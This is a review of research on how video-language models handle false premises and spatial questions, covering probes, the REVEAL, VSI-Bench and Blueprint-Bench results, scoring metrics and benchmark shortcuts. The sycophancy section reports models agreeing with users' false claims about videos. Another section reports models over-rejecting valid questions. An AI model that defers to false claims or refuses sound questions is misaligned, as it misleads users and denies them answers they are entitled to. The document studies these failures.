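A model could fail because it never detects the false detail, or because it detects the detail but answers as if it had not. To distinguish these cases, Nguyen and colleagues examined the eight open models' hidden states, the numbers that each layer of a model computes from the clip and the question. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the premise was true. They kept all the questions about each clip together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not benefit from having been trained on the same clip.

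In seven of the models, the probe was correct about 79 to 83% of the time on an equal mix of true and false visual premises. Those models' own true-or-false answers were correct only 50 to 61% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "representation–action gap", meaning that the hidden states contain information about the mismatch that the answers do not reflect.

The difficulty is that a question's wording partly reveals whether its premise is false. A classifier given only the question's text was right 73.4% of the time on visual premises. False details can sound slightly odd. For example, one false audio premise compares a loop of synthesized electronic music to a 1950s jazz club.

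Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove the influence of wording by subtracting the part of the hidden states related to a numerical summary of the question's text. The probe still reached 77 to 81% on visual premises, but this was only three to seven points better than the text-only classifier. For sound, the same seven models' hidden states gave 67 to 70% even before the subtraction, less than the 71.4% from wording alone. The evidence for a hidden perceptual signal is therefore modest for vision and weak for sound.

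The eighth model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, is a further reason for caution. Its probe was right 99.9% of the time on visual premises, as early as the second layer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to raw output from the model's picture and sound encoders, but the clip is identical for the true and the false premise, so that output alone cannot distinguish them. Some unnoticed difference between the two sets of inputs seems more likely, and a weaker version could affect the other models too.

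Nguyen and colleagues also raised the scores of the models' two rejection options when a probe indicated a false premise. Balanced accuracy, the mean of a model's accuracy on sound questions and its accuracy on misleading ones, rose by 15.0 points on average, or by 9.9 if accuracy on the sound questions could fall by no more than three points. This shows that the probe's information is useful for the test, but not that it came from the video, because a probe that had only learned which premises sound odd would also raise the score.

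The models' second choices provide a smaller piece of evidence. In the seven models that rarely rejected anything, the rejection option came second for 23.0% of the misleading questions, where it was correct, but for only 15.2% of their true twins. The mismatch, or the odd wording, therefore has some effect on how these models rank the options, even when it doesn't change their answer.

Training the probe on the same models with the video withheld would be a more decisive test. If its accuracy stayed near 80%, the signal would come from the text, and if it fell to about 73%, the video would account for the difference. For now, it is plausible that these models sometimes detect a false visual detail and ignore it, but the 80% figure overstates how much they detect from the video.

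### When the user asserts something false

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, test agreement with a user's claims. The sycophancy part of their benchmark, REVEAL, has 186 first-person videos and 2,232 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an accurate description of something in each clip and then made it false in one of four ways:

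- Temporal reordering swaps two consecutive actions.
- Action substitution replaces an action with a similar one, such as "slicing" with "mincing".
- State reversal turns a process around, so that someone pours milk out of a bowl instead of into it.
- Attribute modification changes a property of an object, so that a glass table becomes a wooden one.

A typical prompt begins "I'm a video expert and observed", gives the false description and asks whether it is true. The scores are the percentage of false claims that people or models rejected.

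| False claim about | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | 96.2 | 81.4 | 43.9 | 38.4 | 30.8 | 26.1 |
| Type of action | 80.0 | 77.1 | 47.5 | 36.1 | 28.4 | 23.8 |
| Direction of a process | 97.0 | 81.0 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 31.1 | 27.4 |
| Attribute of an object | 85.0 | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39.5 | 29.2 | 24.5 |
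| All four kinds | 89.6 | 78.9 | 48.1 | 38.6 | 29.9 | 26.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected 38.6% of the false claims and agreed with the other 61.4%. Random guessing would reject half. Because every scored claim is false, a score below 50% only means that the model agreed more often than it disagreed. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, a score well below 50% would mean that the model tends to reject true claims and accept false ones.

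Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score of 38.6% means that it accepted about 61% of the false claims. Measuring how well it judges claims also requires the share of true claims it accepts. If that share is also 61%, its discernment is zero. If it is 95%, its discernment is about 34 points, and the model does use the video but leans heavily towards agreement. Sethuraman and colleagues had the material for this control, since each false description was paired with an accurate one, but the scores in the table cover only the false claims.

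People's scores differ by 17 points between the easiest and hardest of the four kinds of claim, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's differ by only about four. If the model were mostly checking claims against the clip, its scores should vary more between kinds. The small difference fits better with a general tendency to agree.

Sethuraman and colleagues also conclude that models are much more vulnerable to false claims about time than about objects, but their own scores don't support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and all the open models in the table rejected reversed states more often than changed attributes, and only GPT-5-nano fits their conclusion.

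The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and people is 15 or 16 points for claims that reorder events or reverse states, but only three for claims that substitute actions, where people often disagreed about near-synonyms such as "mincing" and "dicing". In a check of 400 claims, all five annotators agreed that 96% described something that does not occur in the clip, so faulty items can explain only a small part of the low scores.

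Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the claims it was tested on, which could have given it an advantage. But when the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote them instead, Gemini's score rose to 83.4%, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Sethuraman and colleagues found that the smaller model's false claims were less subtle, which made them easier to reject.

It is less clear that the user's claim to be an expert caused the agreement. Testing this would require asking about the same descriptions neutrally and comparing the answers. In the true-or-false test by Nguyen and colleagues, no user vouched for the descriptions, and Qwen2.5-Omni still accepted 94% of the false visual ones. The two studies used different models and clips, but this result suggests that much of the apparent deference to the user could be a general bias toward answering yes. Sethuraman and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences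 rewards agreement, which is plausible, but their test cannot isolate that effect.

According to Sethuraman and colleagues, ViSE, a video sycophancy benchmark introduced in *Flattery in Motion* (2025), works by manipulating the prompts. Varying the prompt while keeping the clip and the claim fixed could separate the effect of social pressure from a general tendency to say yes.

### The cost of rejecting too much

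Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94.0% of the false visual premises in the film clips, far more than any open model. But it correctly answered only 50.2% of the visual questions with true premises, worse than every open model except Qwen3-Omni. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to over-rejection, where the model often answers that a valid question contains a mistake.

Some of these rejections may occur because the model cannot find the moment in question and chooses "the visual detail is incorrect" as the safest option. Each model received 50 frames per clip, which is one every six seconds for the longest clips. Nguyen and colleagues rated the quality of their questions but report no human score on the test, so it is hard to judge how many rejections of sound questions would be normal.

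Balanced accuracy counts both kinds of error. A model that correctly answered every question with a true premise but never rejected a false one would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.6%, the highest of the nine models even with its over-rejection counted. Qwen3-Omni scored 45.9%, and the other open models scored between 31.6% and 38.4%.

But balanced accuracy gives questions with false premises half the weight, and most questions people ask about their own videos are probably sound. Suppose that 5% of questions have a false premise, and that a model catches 64% of those and wrongly rejects 12% of the sound ones, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to do on Li and colleagues' image questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it would correctly reject 32 and wrongly reject 114. Nearly four in five of its objections would be mistaken, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

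Over-rejection depends on the test as well as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the image questions of Zhu and colleagues. It scored between 6.5 and 14.25 out of 100, depending on the question format, on false visual premises that call for a refusal. The score is not a simple refusal rate, because it combines how often a model refuses with the quality of its reasons, but the gap from 94% is large. One difference is that every question about the film clips has two options that point to a possible mistake, which may prompt the model to look for one.

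Zhu and colleagues also found that instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse unsupported questions improved its results on unanswerable questions but worsened them on answerable ones.

Other results don't fit a simple trade-off between answering and refusing. On open-ended questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35 on false premises that call for a refusal and 21.75 on questions that it should have answered despite a false premise. If it merely refused too much or too little, one of the two scores should be high. The format of its replies or the grading may partly explain why both are low.

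The open model Qwen3.5-27B did well on both, with 84.25 and 90.5. So a model can reject most false premises that leave nothing to answer and still answer most questions in which the false detail doesn't matter, at least for still images and open-ended questions. Qwen3.5-27B's score on false premises fell to 27.5 when the questions were multiple choice, so its success depends on the question format.

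## What spatial questions demand, and how well models answer them

To correct a false claim about where something is, a model must work out the true location, which is often hard to do from a video. In a photograph of a table, a model can answer "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" by comparing where the two objects appear in the image. In a video, the cup may appear after five seconds and the plate after twenty, each in the middle of its own frame, so comparing their positions in the frame doesn't answer the question.

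### Why a video is harder than a picture

Suppose someone stands in the middle of a room, films a lamp 3 metres away, then turns on the spot and films a door 4 metres away. If the camera turned through an angle φ, the distance between the lamp and the door is

d = √(3² + 4² − 2 · 3 · 4 · cos φ).

If a camera films a lamp and then turns to film a door, and the two are 3 and 4 metres from the camera, the distance between them depends on the angle of the turn. It is 3.6 metres for a turn of 60°, 5 metres for a quarter turn and 7 metres for a half turn, yet the pictures of the lamp and the door are the same in all three cases. The only evidence for the angle is in the frames between them. A model has to find things that appear in two successive frames, work out from their shift how far the camera turned, and add up the turns. If the person filming also walks, the model must keep track of position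 too, and small mistakes accumulate.

*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses ordered still views of scanned rooms rather than continuous video. For 13 of its 16 question types, it takes two views that each show some of the objects in question but none of the others, and links them with "bridge views" of the space in between. No single view contains the answer to these questions. The paper's experiments indicate that models depend on the bridge views to combine what the other two show.

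The question may also call for a viewpoint that no frame shows. Egocentric descriptions give positions relative to a viewer, such as "to my left", while allocentric descriptions give them relative to the scene, as a floor plan does. Each frame is egocentric, showing the scene from the camera's position. To say where the stool is for someone standing by the stove and facing the TV, a model has to turn the camera's views into something like a floor plan, then work out where the stool is relative to that person.

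### The questions in VSI-Bench

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark that later work on spatial questions often uses. It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces, including homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from three public collections of room scans: 150 from ARKitScenes, 88 from ScanNet and 50 from ScanNet++. The scans include 3D models in which a labeled box surrounds each object, so software could fill in question templates and compute the answers. People wrote only the route-planning questions.

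There are eight types of question. The examples below, slightly shortened, all concern the same apartment.

| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many bookshelves are in this room? | 2 |
| Object size | How long is the sofa's longest dimension, in centimetres? | 282 |
| Absolute distance | How far apart are the kettle and the suitcase at their closest points, in metres? | 1.8 |
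| Room size | What is the size of this room, in square metres? | 54.1 |
| Relative distance | Which is closest to the shoe rack: the microwave, the trash can, the pillow or the plant? | One of four objects |
| Relative direction | If I stand by the sofa and face the suitcase, where is the microwave? | Front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right |
| Appearance order | In what order do the microwave, sofa, trash can and pillow first appear? | One of four orders |
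| Route plan | Start at the door, facing the table. Go forward to the table, turn [fill in], go forward to the power strip. | Left, right or back |

Yang and colleagues dropped questions whose possible answers were too close to distinguish reliably. In a relative-distance question, for example, the distances of any two options had to differ by at least 15 centimetres, or 30 in rooms larger than 40 square metres. They also left out very small objects, so that errors would reflect spatial ability more than the ability to see fine detail. Reviewers then answered the questions without knowing the computed answers and flagged any they thought wrong. Annotation errors still remained, and later work corrected some of the scores.

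The eight question types differ in how much of a map of the room a model needs to answer them. Appearance order requires no map, since the model only has to notice when each object first comes into view. Counting requires enough of a map to recognize that the chair seen at ten seconds is the same one that appeared at three. Route planning requires a map and keeping track of which way the imagined robot is facing after each move.

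### Working out a direction

The relative-direction questions are a good example of what a correct answer involves. Put the person at (0, 0) on a floor plan, the object they are facing at (0, 3) and the object in question at (2, −1). The facing direction is then the vector (0, 3), and the vector to the object is (2, −1). Two short calculations locate it:

- The dot product is 0 · 2 + 3 · (−1) = −3. It is positive for objects in front and negative for objects behind, so this one is behind.
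- The cross product is 0 · (−1) − 3 · 2 = −6. It is positive for objects on the left and negative for objects on the right, so this one is on the right.

The answer is back-right.

VSI-Bench has three versions of this question. The easy version allows only left or right. The medium version adds "back", which means the person would have to turn at least 135 degrees to face the object. The hard version uses the four quadrants. In the example the turn is about 117 degrees, so the correct answer is "right" in the easy and medium versions and "back-right" in the hard one.

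If the person filming stood in the same spot but pointed the camera the other way, toward (0, −3), the dot product would be 3 and the cross product 6, so the object would appear at the front-left of the picture. A model that based its answer on the picture would answer "front-left", and both "front" and "left" would be wrong. Yang and colleagues found mistakes like this in the explanations of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model they tested. In one video, the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to a wall with a window. Asked about the route from the door to the bed and on to the window, the model answered that the turn was to the right, but someone who had walked in from the door would have to turn left.

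Current models can do the arithmetic easily, but the later results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in getting the coordinates from the frames.

### Scoring a measurement

A model that answers 1.9 metres when the true distance is 1.8 has done well, so exact matching would be a poor way to grade numbers. Yang and colleagues use mean relative accuracy (MRA), which checks an answer against ten error tolerances and averages the results. With y as the true value and ŷ as the model's answer,

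MRA = (1/10) · Σ 1(|ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ), for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95,

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The tolerances therefore run from 50% down to 5%.

Suppose an object is 2.00 metres long and the model answers 2.44. The relative error is 0.44 / 2.00 = 0.22, or 22%. This is within the tolerances of 50, 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25% but not those of 20, 15, 10 and 5%, so the answer passes six of ten checks and scores 0.6.

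An answer that is off by half or more scores 0, and one within 5% scores 1. MRA is a sensible measure for sizes and distances but a less natural one for counts. If a model counts three chairs when there are two, the error is 50% and the score is 0. If it counts three when there are four, the error is 25% and the score is 0.5, although both counts are off by one.

MRA also scores a good guess as highly as a measurement. The guess of "three metres" for the golfer would score 0.8 if he stood 3.5 metres from the hole. Many answers in VSI-Bench can be guessed this way, especially the sizes of common objects.

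### What the first tests found

The original VSI-Bench results are outdated because the models tested are several generations old, but people still use some of the findings to interpret spatial scores.

People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, with unlimited time and viewings. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.8% on the same sample, about 30 points lower. Yang and colleagues report a gap of 33 points, apparently because they compared people's score on the sample with the model's score on the full set.

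The gap varies widely by question type. People scored between 94% and 100% on five of the eight types. Their overall average was 79%, so they must have averaged about 50% on the other three (object size, room size and absolute distance). Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 45.6% on those three and 50.7% on the other five. People were therefore only slightly better than the model at estimating measurements, but far better at counting, comparing distances, working out directions, planning routes and remembering the order in which things appeared. The average across all eight types understates how far the model trailed people in understanding the layout of a room.

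Yang and colleagues then asked the model to explain 163 of its wrong answers step by step, and sorted the errors by hand. About 71% involved spatial reasoning, in which the model either got the relationship between objects wrong or failed to convert between the camera's view and the layout of the room. The rest came from misidentified objects or mistakes in logic or language. In one case the model mistook a dresser for the table and gave a length of 200 centimetres instead of 63. In another, it estimated the gap between a table and a sofa by counting seven floorboards and assuming each was half a metre wide, several times the width of an ordinary floorboard.

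The 71% is a rough estimate. The model wrote its explanations after answering, so they may not describe how it reached the answers. The boundary between perception and reasoning also depends on how one defines them. Misjudging the width of a floorboard, for example, is arguably an error of perception.

Some smaller experiments suggest that these models used little of the room's geometry. Giving them more frames made only a marginal difference. When Yang and colleagues replaced the frames with captions written by another model, GPT-4o's score fell only from 34.0% to 29.3%. Captions can mention a sofa and a lamp but rarely give the distance between them in metres, so GPT-4o seems to have relied mostly on which objects were there.

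#### Step-by-step prompting

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average on VSI-Bench by about 4%, although step-by-step reasoning usually helped with text problems in 2024. Having the model draft several plans and choose among them lowered the average by about the same amount, and taking a majority vote over five reasoned answers lowered it by 1.1%. The largest losses, 8 to 21%, were on questions about object and room sizes. On a sample from VideoMME, a general video benchmark, the step-by-step prompt raised the score from 77.2% to 79.8%.

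A likely reason is that writing out the steps cannot supply a distance that the model never extracted from the frames. It can even make the answer worse, because combining estimates, such as seven floorboards at half a metre each, compounds their errors. The finding has partly held up, as Li and colleagues also found in 2026 that step-by-step prompting brought no consistent benefit on much newer models.

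#### Maps drawn by the model

Yang and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark the center of each object on a 10-by-10 grid that served as a rough floor plan. They measured the distance between every pair of objects on the model's map and counted it as correct if it was within one grid unit of the distance on the true map. The distances were correct for 64% of the closest pairs, 28% of pairs about six units apart and none of the most distant pairs. They concluded that the model builds "a series of local world models" rather than one map of the whole room.

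The scoring accounts for some of that decline. A tolerance of one unit is half of a two-unit distance but only a ninth of a nine-unit distance, so estimates with the same relative error fail far more often at long range. The conclusion may still be correct, since errors do accumulate when a model stitches frames together, but a relative tolerance like the one in MRA would have tested it more fairly.

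Drawing the map first did help with one type of question, relative distance, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 56%. The 46% matches its score on the 400-question sample, which has 50 questions of each type, so the test probably used that sample and the gain was five questions. The same method raised the accuracy of one open model, LLaVA-Video-72B, from 36% to 42%, but lowered that of its smaller version from 40% to 32%.

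Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 66% when it was given the true map, and to 78% when that map used a finer 20-by-20 grid. Even an accurate map doesn't determine every answer, because it shows only the objects' centers, while the questions ask about their closest points. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the objects' locations, without any change in how it reasoned about them.

### Recognizing how the camera moved

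A model that combines frames into a layout has to account for how the camera moved between them. Sethuraman and colleagues tested whether models can identify this movement in another part of REVEAL, which uses videos of motionless scenes. The camera pans left or right, tilts up or down, or zooms in or out, and the model has to choose the right movement. People were right 98% of the time.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right between 22% and 26% of the time on each of the six movements. The published table gives its average as 20.0%, which must be wrong because all six scores are higher. Their average is 24.3%. The other models' published averages match their scores, apart from rounding.

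The difference matters because guessing among six movements would be right 16.7% of the time. There seem to be about 300 clips, so a guesser's score would typically vary by about two points by chance. A score of 24.3% is clearly better than guessing, but 20.0% might not be. The other five models scored between 13.7% and 18.0%, no better than guessing.

These results are unlikely to come from models mixing up the names of pan directions. When a camera pans right, objects in the picture slide left, so a model might detect the movement but name the opposite direction. A model that did this consistently would score close to zero on pans, and no model scored that low.

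The clips were somewhat artificial. The software made pans by sliding a window across a doubled picture, so objects that left on one side came back on the other. Sethuraman and colleagues also rendered clips with a 3D camera, which makes near objects shift more than distant ones, but scores rose by only about two points. Longer clips, higher frame rates and stronger zooms did not help either.

Sethuraman and colleagues also used real driving footage and asked whether the car changed lanes. People made no mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected only 24 of the 118 lane changes, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected 18. The published accuracies imply that Gemini also reported a change in 11 of the 82 clips without one, and Qwen in 14. A model's discernment is the share of clips with a lane change in which it reported one, minus the share of clips without a change in which it reported one. Gemini's is about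 7 points, and Qwen's is about −2. Always answering that the car stayed in its lane would be right for 41% of the clips, while Gemini scored 47.5% and Qwen 43.0%. The researchers noticed that models often said the car stayed in its lane, so the models may have been relying on what cars usually do.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the weakness fits with the missing camera data described at the start. A model that cannot work out the camera's movement from the pictures lacks the angle φ needed in the lamp and door examples.

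### Scores in late 2026

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison of models with people. It is a benchmark of judgments that people make at a glance, such as whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars. It has 522 tasks, 234 about videos and the rest about still images. Answers are in free text, and Claude Opus 5 passes an answer only if it meets every criterion on a list.

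The table shows the leading models and the human baseline. The last column covers both images and videos, and includes questions about hidden objects, unusual viewpoints and whether something fits or is within reach.

| | All tasks (%) | Videos (%) | Physical and spatial tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 47.9 | 45.8 |
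| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra without the image or video | 6.6 | 11.7 | 5.5 |

GPT-6 Astra's score on the physical and spatial tasks drops by 48 points without the image or video, so guessing does not hide the gap between models and people on this test. Videos were harder than images for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 points on average, and for people, by about two points.

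Reviewers accepted only 15% of the tasks annotators submitted, and one condition was unanimous agreement on the answer. Requiring agreement raises the human score, as it does in the Video Thinking Test, but the review process Guo and colleagues describe did not select tasks based on how hard they were for models.

Models are improving quickly. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6%. Scale Labs, the evaluation site of the company that helped create the benchmark, has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so those two models are effectively tied.

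Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attribute 53% to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture doesn't show and only 5% to faulty logic. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 2024 finding that 71% of errors came from spatial reasoning, because Guo and colleagues count mistakes about scale, geometry and facing direction as perception, while Yang and colleagues counted many of these as spatial reasoning. Both sets of results fit the explanation that models mostly go wrong when they extract the layout and seldom when they draw conclusions from it. Misjudging size and fit caused 62% of failures on whether an action was feasible and 56% of failures on whether something was within reach.

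#### Predicting a change

Li and colleagues made the task harder by asking about a scene after a change that the model never sees. For example, someone moves the bed 1.5 metres north, and the question is where it now is relative to another object. People scored 87.2%, the best of 21 models (Gemini 3.5 Flash) scored 58.0%, and random guessing gets 25.9%. Li and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra, which could probably score higher.

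Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 67% when nothing changed, 45.3% when a single object was moved, turned or removed, and 69.4% when the entire room was rotated. One reason it did better with a rotated room than with a single changed object may be that some rotation questions can be answered without accounting for the rotation. For example, the chair's position from the point of view of someone at the sofa facing the window stays the same when the sofa, window and chair all turn together.

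Small models did much worse than chance on these questions. Random guessing gets 31.6% right, but the open model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 6.3%, and Spatial-MLLM, which was trained specifically for spatial tasks, scored 2.3%. Scores this low imply a consistent mistake. Most likely, the models changed the answer because the question mentioned a rotation, without checking whether the rotation affected it. Alibaba's much stronger Qwen3.7-Plus got more than 80% of the same questions right. The working definition of reasoning used here requires an answer to stay the same when nothing relevant changes, and by that definition this is one of the clearest differences between weak and strong models on any spatial test.

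Training on spatial questions did not prevent such mistakes. The six specialized models scored between 25.7% and 29.1% overall, below every general-purpose model. One of them belongs to the SenseNova-SI family. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports that an earlier version had the best results at the time on VSI-Bench and four other spatial benchmarks. The comparison is a little unfair, because Li and colleagues told all models to reason step by step, which may not suit small models trained to answer directly. Even so, a top score on VSI-Bench evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can answer a different kind of spatial question well.

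Li and colleagues also gave models the missing information by writing out the objects' positions, sizes and orientations as text, according to Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大*, a Chinese news report on the benchmark. The proprietary models gained 30.7 points on average and the general open models 10.9. The text turns a question into a calculation like the one with the dot and cross products, and the proprietary models can apparently do much of that. This agrees with the effect of the true map in 2024 and is the best evidence so far that strong models are limited mainly by their ability to recover the layout from pictures. The smaller gain of the open models suggests that they also have trouble with the calculation.

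### Where models match people

On at least one spatial test, a model has matched the human baseline. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models look at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draw its floor plan. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people, on a scale where a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497. When Andon Labs released the test in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.362.

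The model has to join separate photographs into one layout, so the task resembles the problem of objects that never share a frame. The scoring, however, concerns which rooms connect to which. Half of the score is the number of connections that the drawn and true plans share, divided by the number of distinct connections across both plans. If each plan has six doorways and four match, this part is 4 / 8 = 0.5. Most of the rest depends on the number of rooms and doors and how the doors are distributed. None of the six parts of the score measures distances or room sizes.

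The scoring also ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror image of the correct plan gets the same score as the plan itself. A model could therefore match people on Blueprint-Bench 2 and still confuse left and right throughout, which would lead it to get the direction questions in VSI-Bench wrong.

The tie is also approximate, because people did only 12 of the 50 apartments and the models could keep notes on lessons from one apartment to use in the next. The human score of 0.586 is also well below the maximum, whereas people score above 90% on most tests of direction and relative distance. Gemini 4 Carbon's result shows that current models can work out the layout of a home from scattered views about as well as people can from photographs, which the models of 2025 were far from being able to do. It does not yet show that models can match people at estimating distances in metres or judging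 directions in a video.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, are missing from the Blueprint-Bench 2 ranking and from the tests by Guo and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, so the highest scores given here may be out of date.

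## Answering spatial questions without seeing the video

A model can do fairly well on some spatial questions without measuring anything. GPT-5 scored 53.3% on VSI-Bench's counting questions with the video, according to Cai's published figures. Giving the same answer to every counting question scores 62.1%.

When Yang and colleagues introduced VSI-Bench, they included a baseline that gives the most common answer for each type of question without using the video. It averages 34.0% across all eight types, the same as GPT-4o scored with the video in 2024.

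### Typical refrigerators and typical answers

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut. One of them, the knowledge-based shortcut, relies on facts about the world. Their example is the question "How tall is the refrigerator in this image?" Refrigerators are usually 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model can answer 165 cm without looking. For any true height in that range, this answer scores at least 0.8 under VSI-Bench's mean relative accuracy (MRA).

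A statistical shortcut relies on patterns in the test's questions and answers. Over half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are 3 or fewer, so a model can score well by always predicting "2". In questions about the order in which objects appear, clocks are fourth in all 50 correct answers that mention them, and ceiling lights are first in more than 80% of the correct answers that mention them.

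Knowledge of refrigerator heights is also useful in homes outside the test, but the rule that clocks come fourth probably isn't. Some patterns are harder to classify. If "lamp" is often the right answer to "What is closest to the desk?", this may be because people put lamps on desks, or because the software happened to pick such scenes.

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as a pattern that lets an assistant answer a question meant to test vision without using the picture, whether or not the pattern is true of the world. Reciting the usual height of a refrigerator is a shortcut, but judging a sofa's length against a door of known height is not, because the comparison requires the picture. The recited height may still help a user, but a question that can be answered this way is a flawed test of vision.

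### What always answering "2" earns

The scoring formula makes the skewed counts more valuable to a guesser. MRA gives a tenth of a point for each of ten tolerances that the relative error stays under. If a room has three chairs and the model answers "2", the error is

|2 − 3| / 3 ≈ 0.333.

If the true count is three, an answer of two has a relative error of about 0.33. That is below the tolerances of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 but not the six stricter ones, so the wrong answer scores 0.4. The same answer scores 1 when the true count is two. If the true count is four, it scores 0, because the error is exactly 50% and the formula requires an error below 50%.

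The score for always answering "2" is therefore the share of questions whose answer is 2, plus 0.4 times the share whose answer is 3. If, say, 50% of the answers were 2 and 30% were 3, the score would be 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.62, close to the published baseline.

The formula also favors low guesses, because it divides the error by the true count. Answering "2" for three chairs scores 0.4, but answering "3" for two chairs scores 0. Suppose a model that has watched the video assigns a 60% probability to three chairs and 40% to two. Answering "3" would score 0.60 on average, and answering "2" would score 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.64, so the model would score higher by giving the answer it rates as less likely.

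When Yang and colleagues tested LongVILA-8B, an open model, without showing it the video, it scored 47.5% on counting because it often answered "2".

### Why a blind test misses the problem

Blind tests of VSI-Bench have mostly suggested that models need the video to answer its questions. When Yang and colleagues withheld the video from six of the strongest models of 2024, the models generally did worse than the constant-answer baseline. GPT-4o averaged only 14.5%. Object size was an exception, presumably because the models had learned how big common objects are.

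A newer model, GPT-5.4, gave a similar result. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on samples of 12 spatial benchmarks, giving it only the questions and answer options. It scored 67.5% on EmbSpatial-Bench, which uses still images (chance is 25%), and 37.1% on STI-Bench, which uses videos (chance is 20%). On VSI-Bench it scored 27.1%, slightly below chance (29.3%).

That sample has 498 questions, exactly a fifth of VSI-Bench's 2,490 multiple-choice questions, so it seems to leave out the benchmark's numerical questions. If so, the test didn't include questions about counts and sizes, where knowing typical values helps most.

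Even a complete blind test would miss statistical shortcuts, because a model that hasn't been trained on similar questions won't have learned patterns specific to the test, such as clocks coming fourth. But developers often train models on questions generated in the same way as the test, and those models can learn such patterns.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

To find these patterns, Brown and colleagues train a model on the test itself, without the pictures. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, works as follows:

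1. Split the questions into five equal parts. For VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, each part has 1,026.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, with no images or video.
3. Have the trained model answer the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Start again from the untrained model with a different part held out, until each part has been the held-out one once.

Each question thus gets an answer from a model that did not train on it. Simply memorizing the answers doesn't help, so a high score must come from patterns that recur across questions. The procedure produces three measures:

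- The benchmark score is the average score on the held-out questions. It estimates how much of the test a model can answer from text alone once it has learned the test's patterns.
- The bias score of a question x, written s(x), is the trained model's confidence in the correct answer when x was in the held-out part. A high s(x) means that the question is easy to guess.
- The gain is the benchmark score minus the score of the same model before training, also without pictures. It measures how much the test's own patterns add to what the model already knew.

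Brown and colleagues have revised their paper since 2025, and the gains are now considerably smaller than in the first version.

| Benchmark | Content | Gain (points) | Gain in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Template questions about videos of rooms | +17.9 | +31.4 |
| CV-Bench | Template questions about images | +13.1 | +33.3 |
| VideoMME | Varied questions about general videos | +4.1 | +6.4 |
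| MMMU | College-level questions with images | −0.7 | +8.6 |

The template-based benchmarks have by far the largest gains in both versions. This makes sense because filling in the same sentence hundreds of times produces regularities that a model can learn from a few thousand examples. MMMU's questions are much more varied, and training on them did not help.

A benchmark can show a small gain and still be partly answerable without the video. VideoMME's gain is only 4.1 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2% on it without the video, 33 points above chance. The gain leaves out whatever the untrained model could already answer, so it can miss knowledge-based shortcuts. A blind test can miss statistical shortcuts, so a benchmark needs to pass both tests.

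The gain may also be somewhat too high. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that questions about the same scene can end up in different parts. VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per video, and an unusual combination of objects could identify a room even from the text alone. The model might then use facts about that room learned from other questions. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same part would prevent this.

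#### Finding out which pattern is responsible

Inspecting a trained language model doesn't show which patterns it used. Brown and colleagues therefore also ran the test with a random forest, a simpler program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are features chosen by hand, such as the average size of each kind of object in the four parts of the data used for training.

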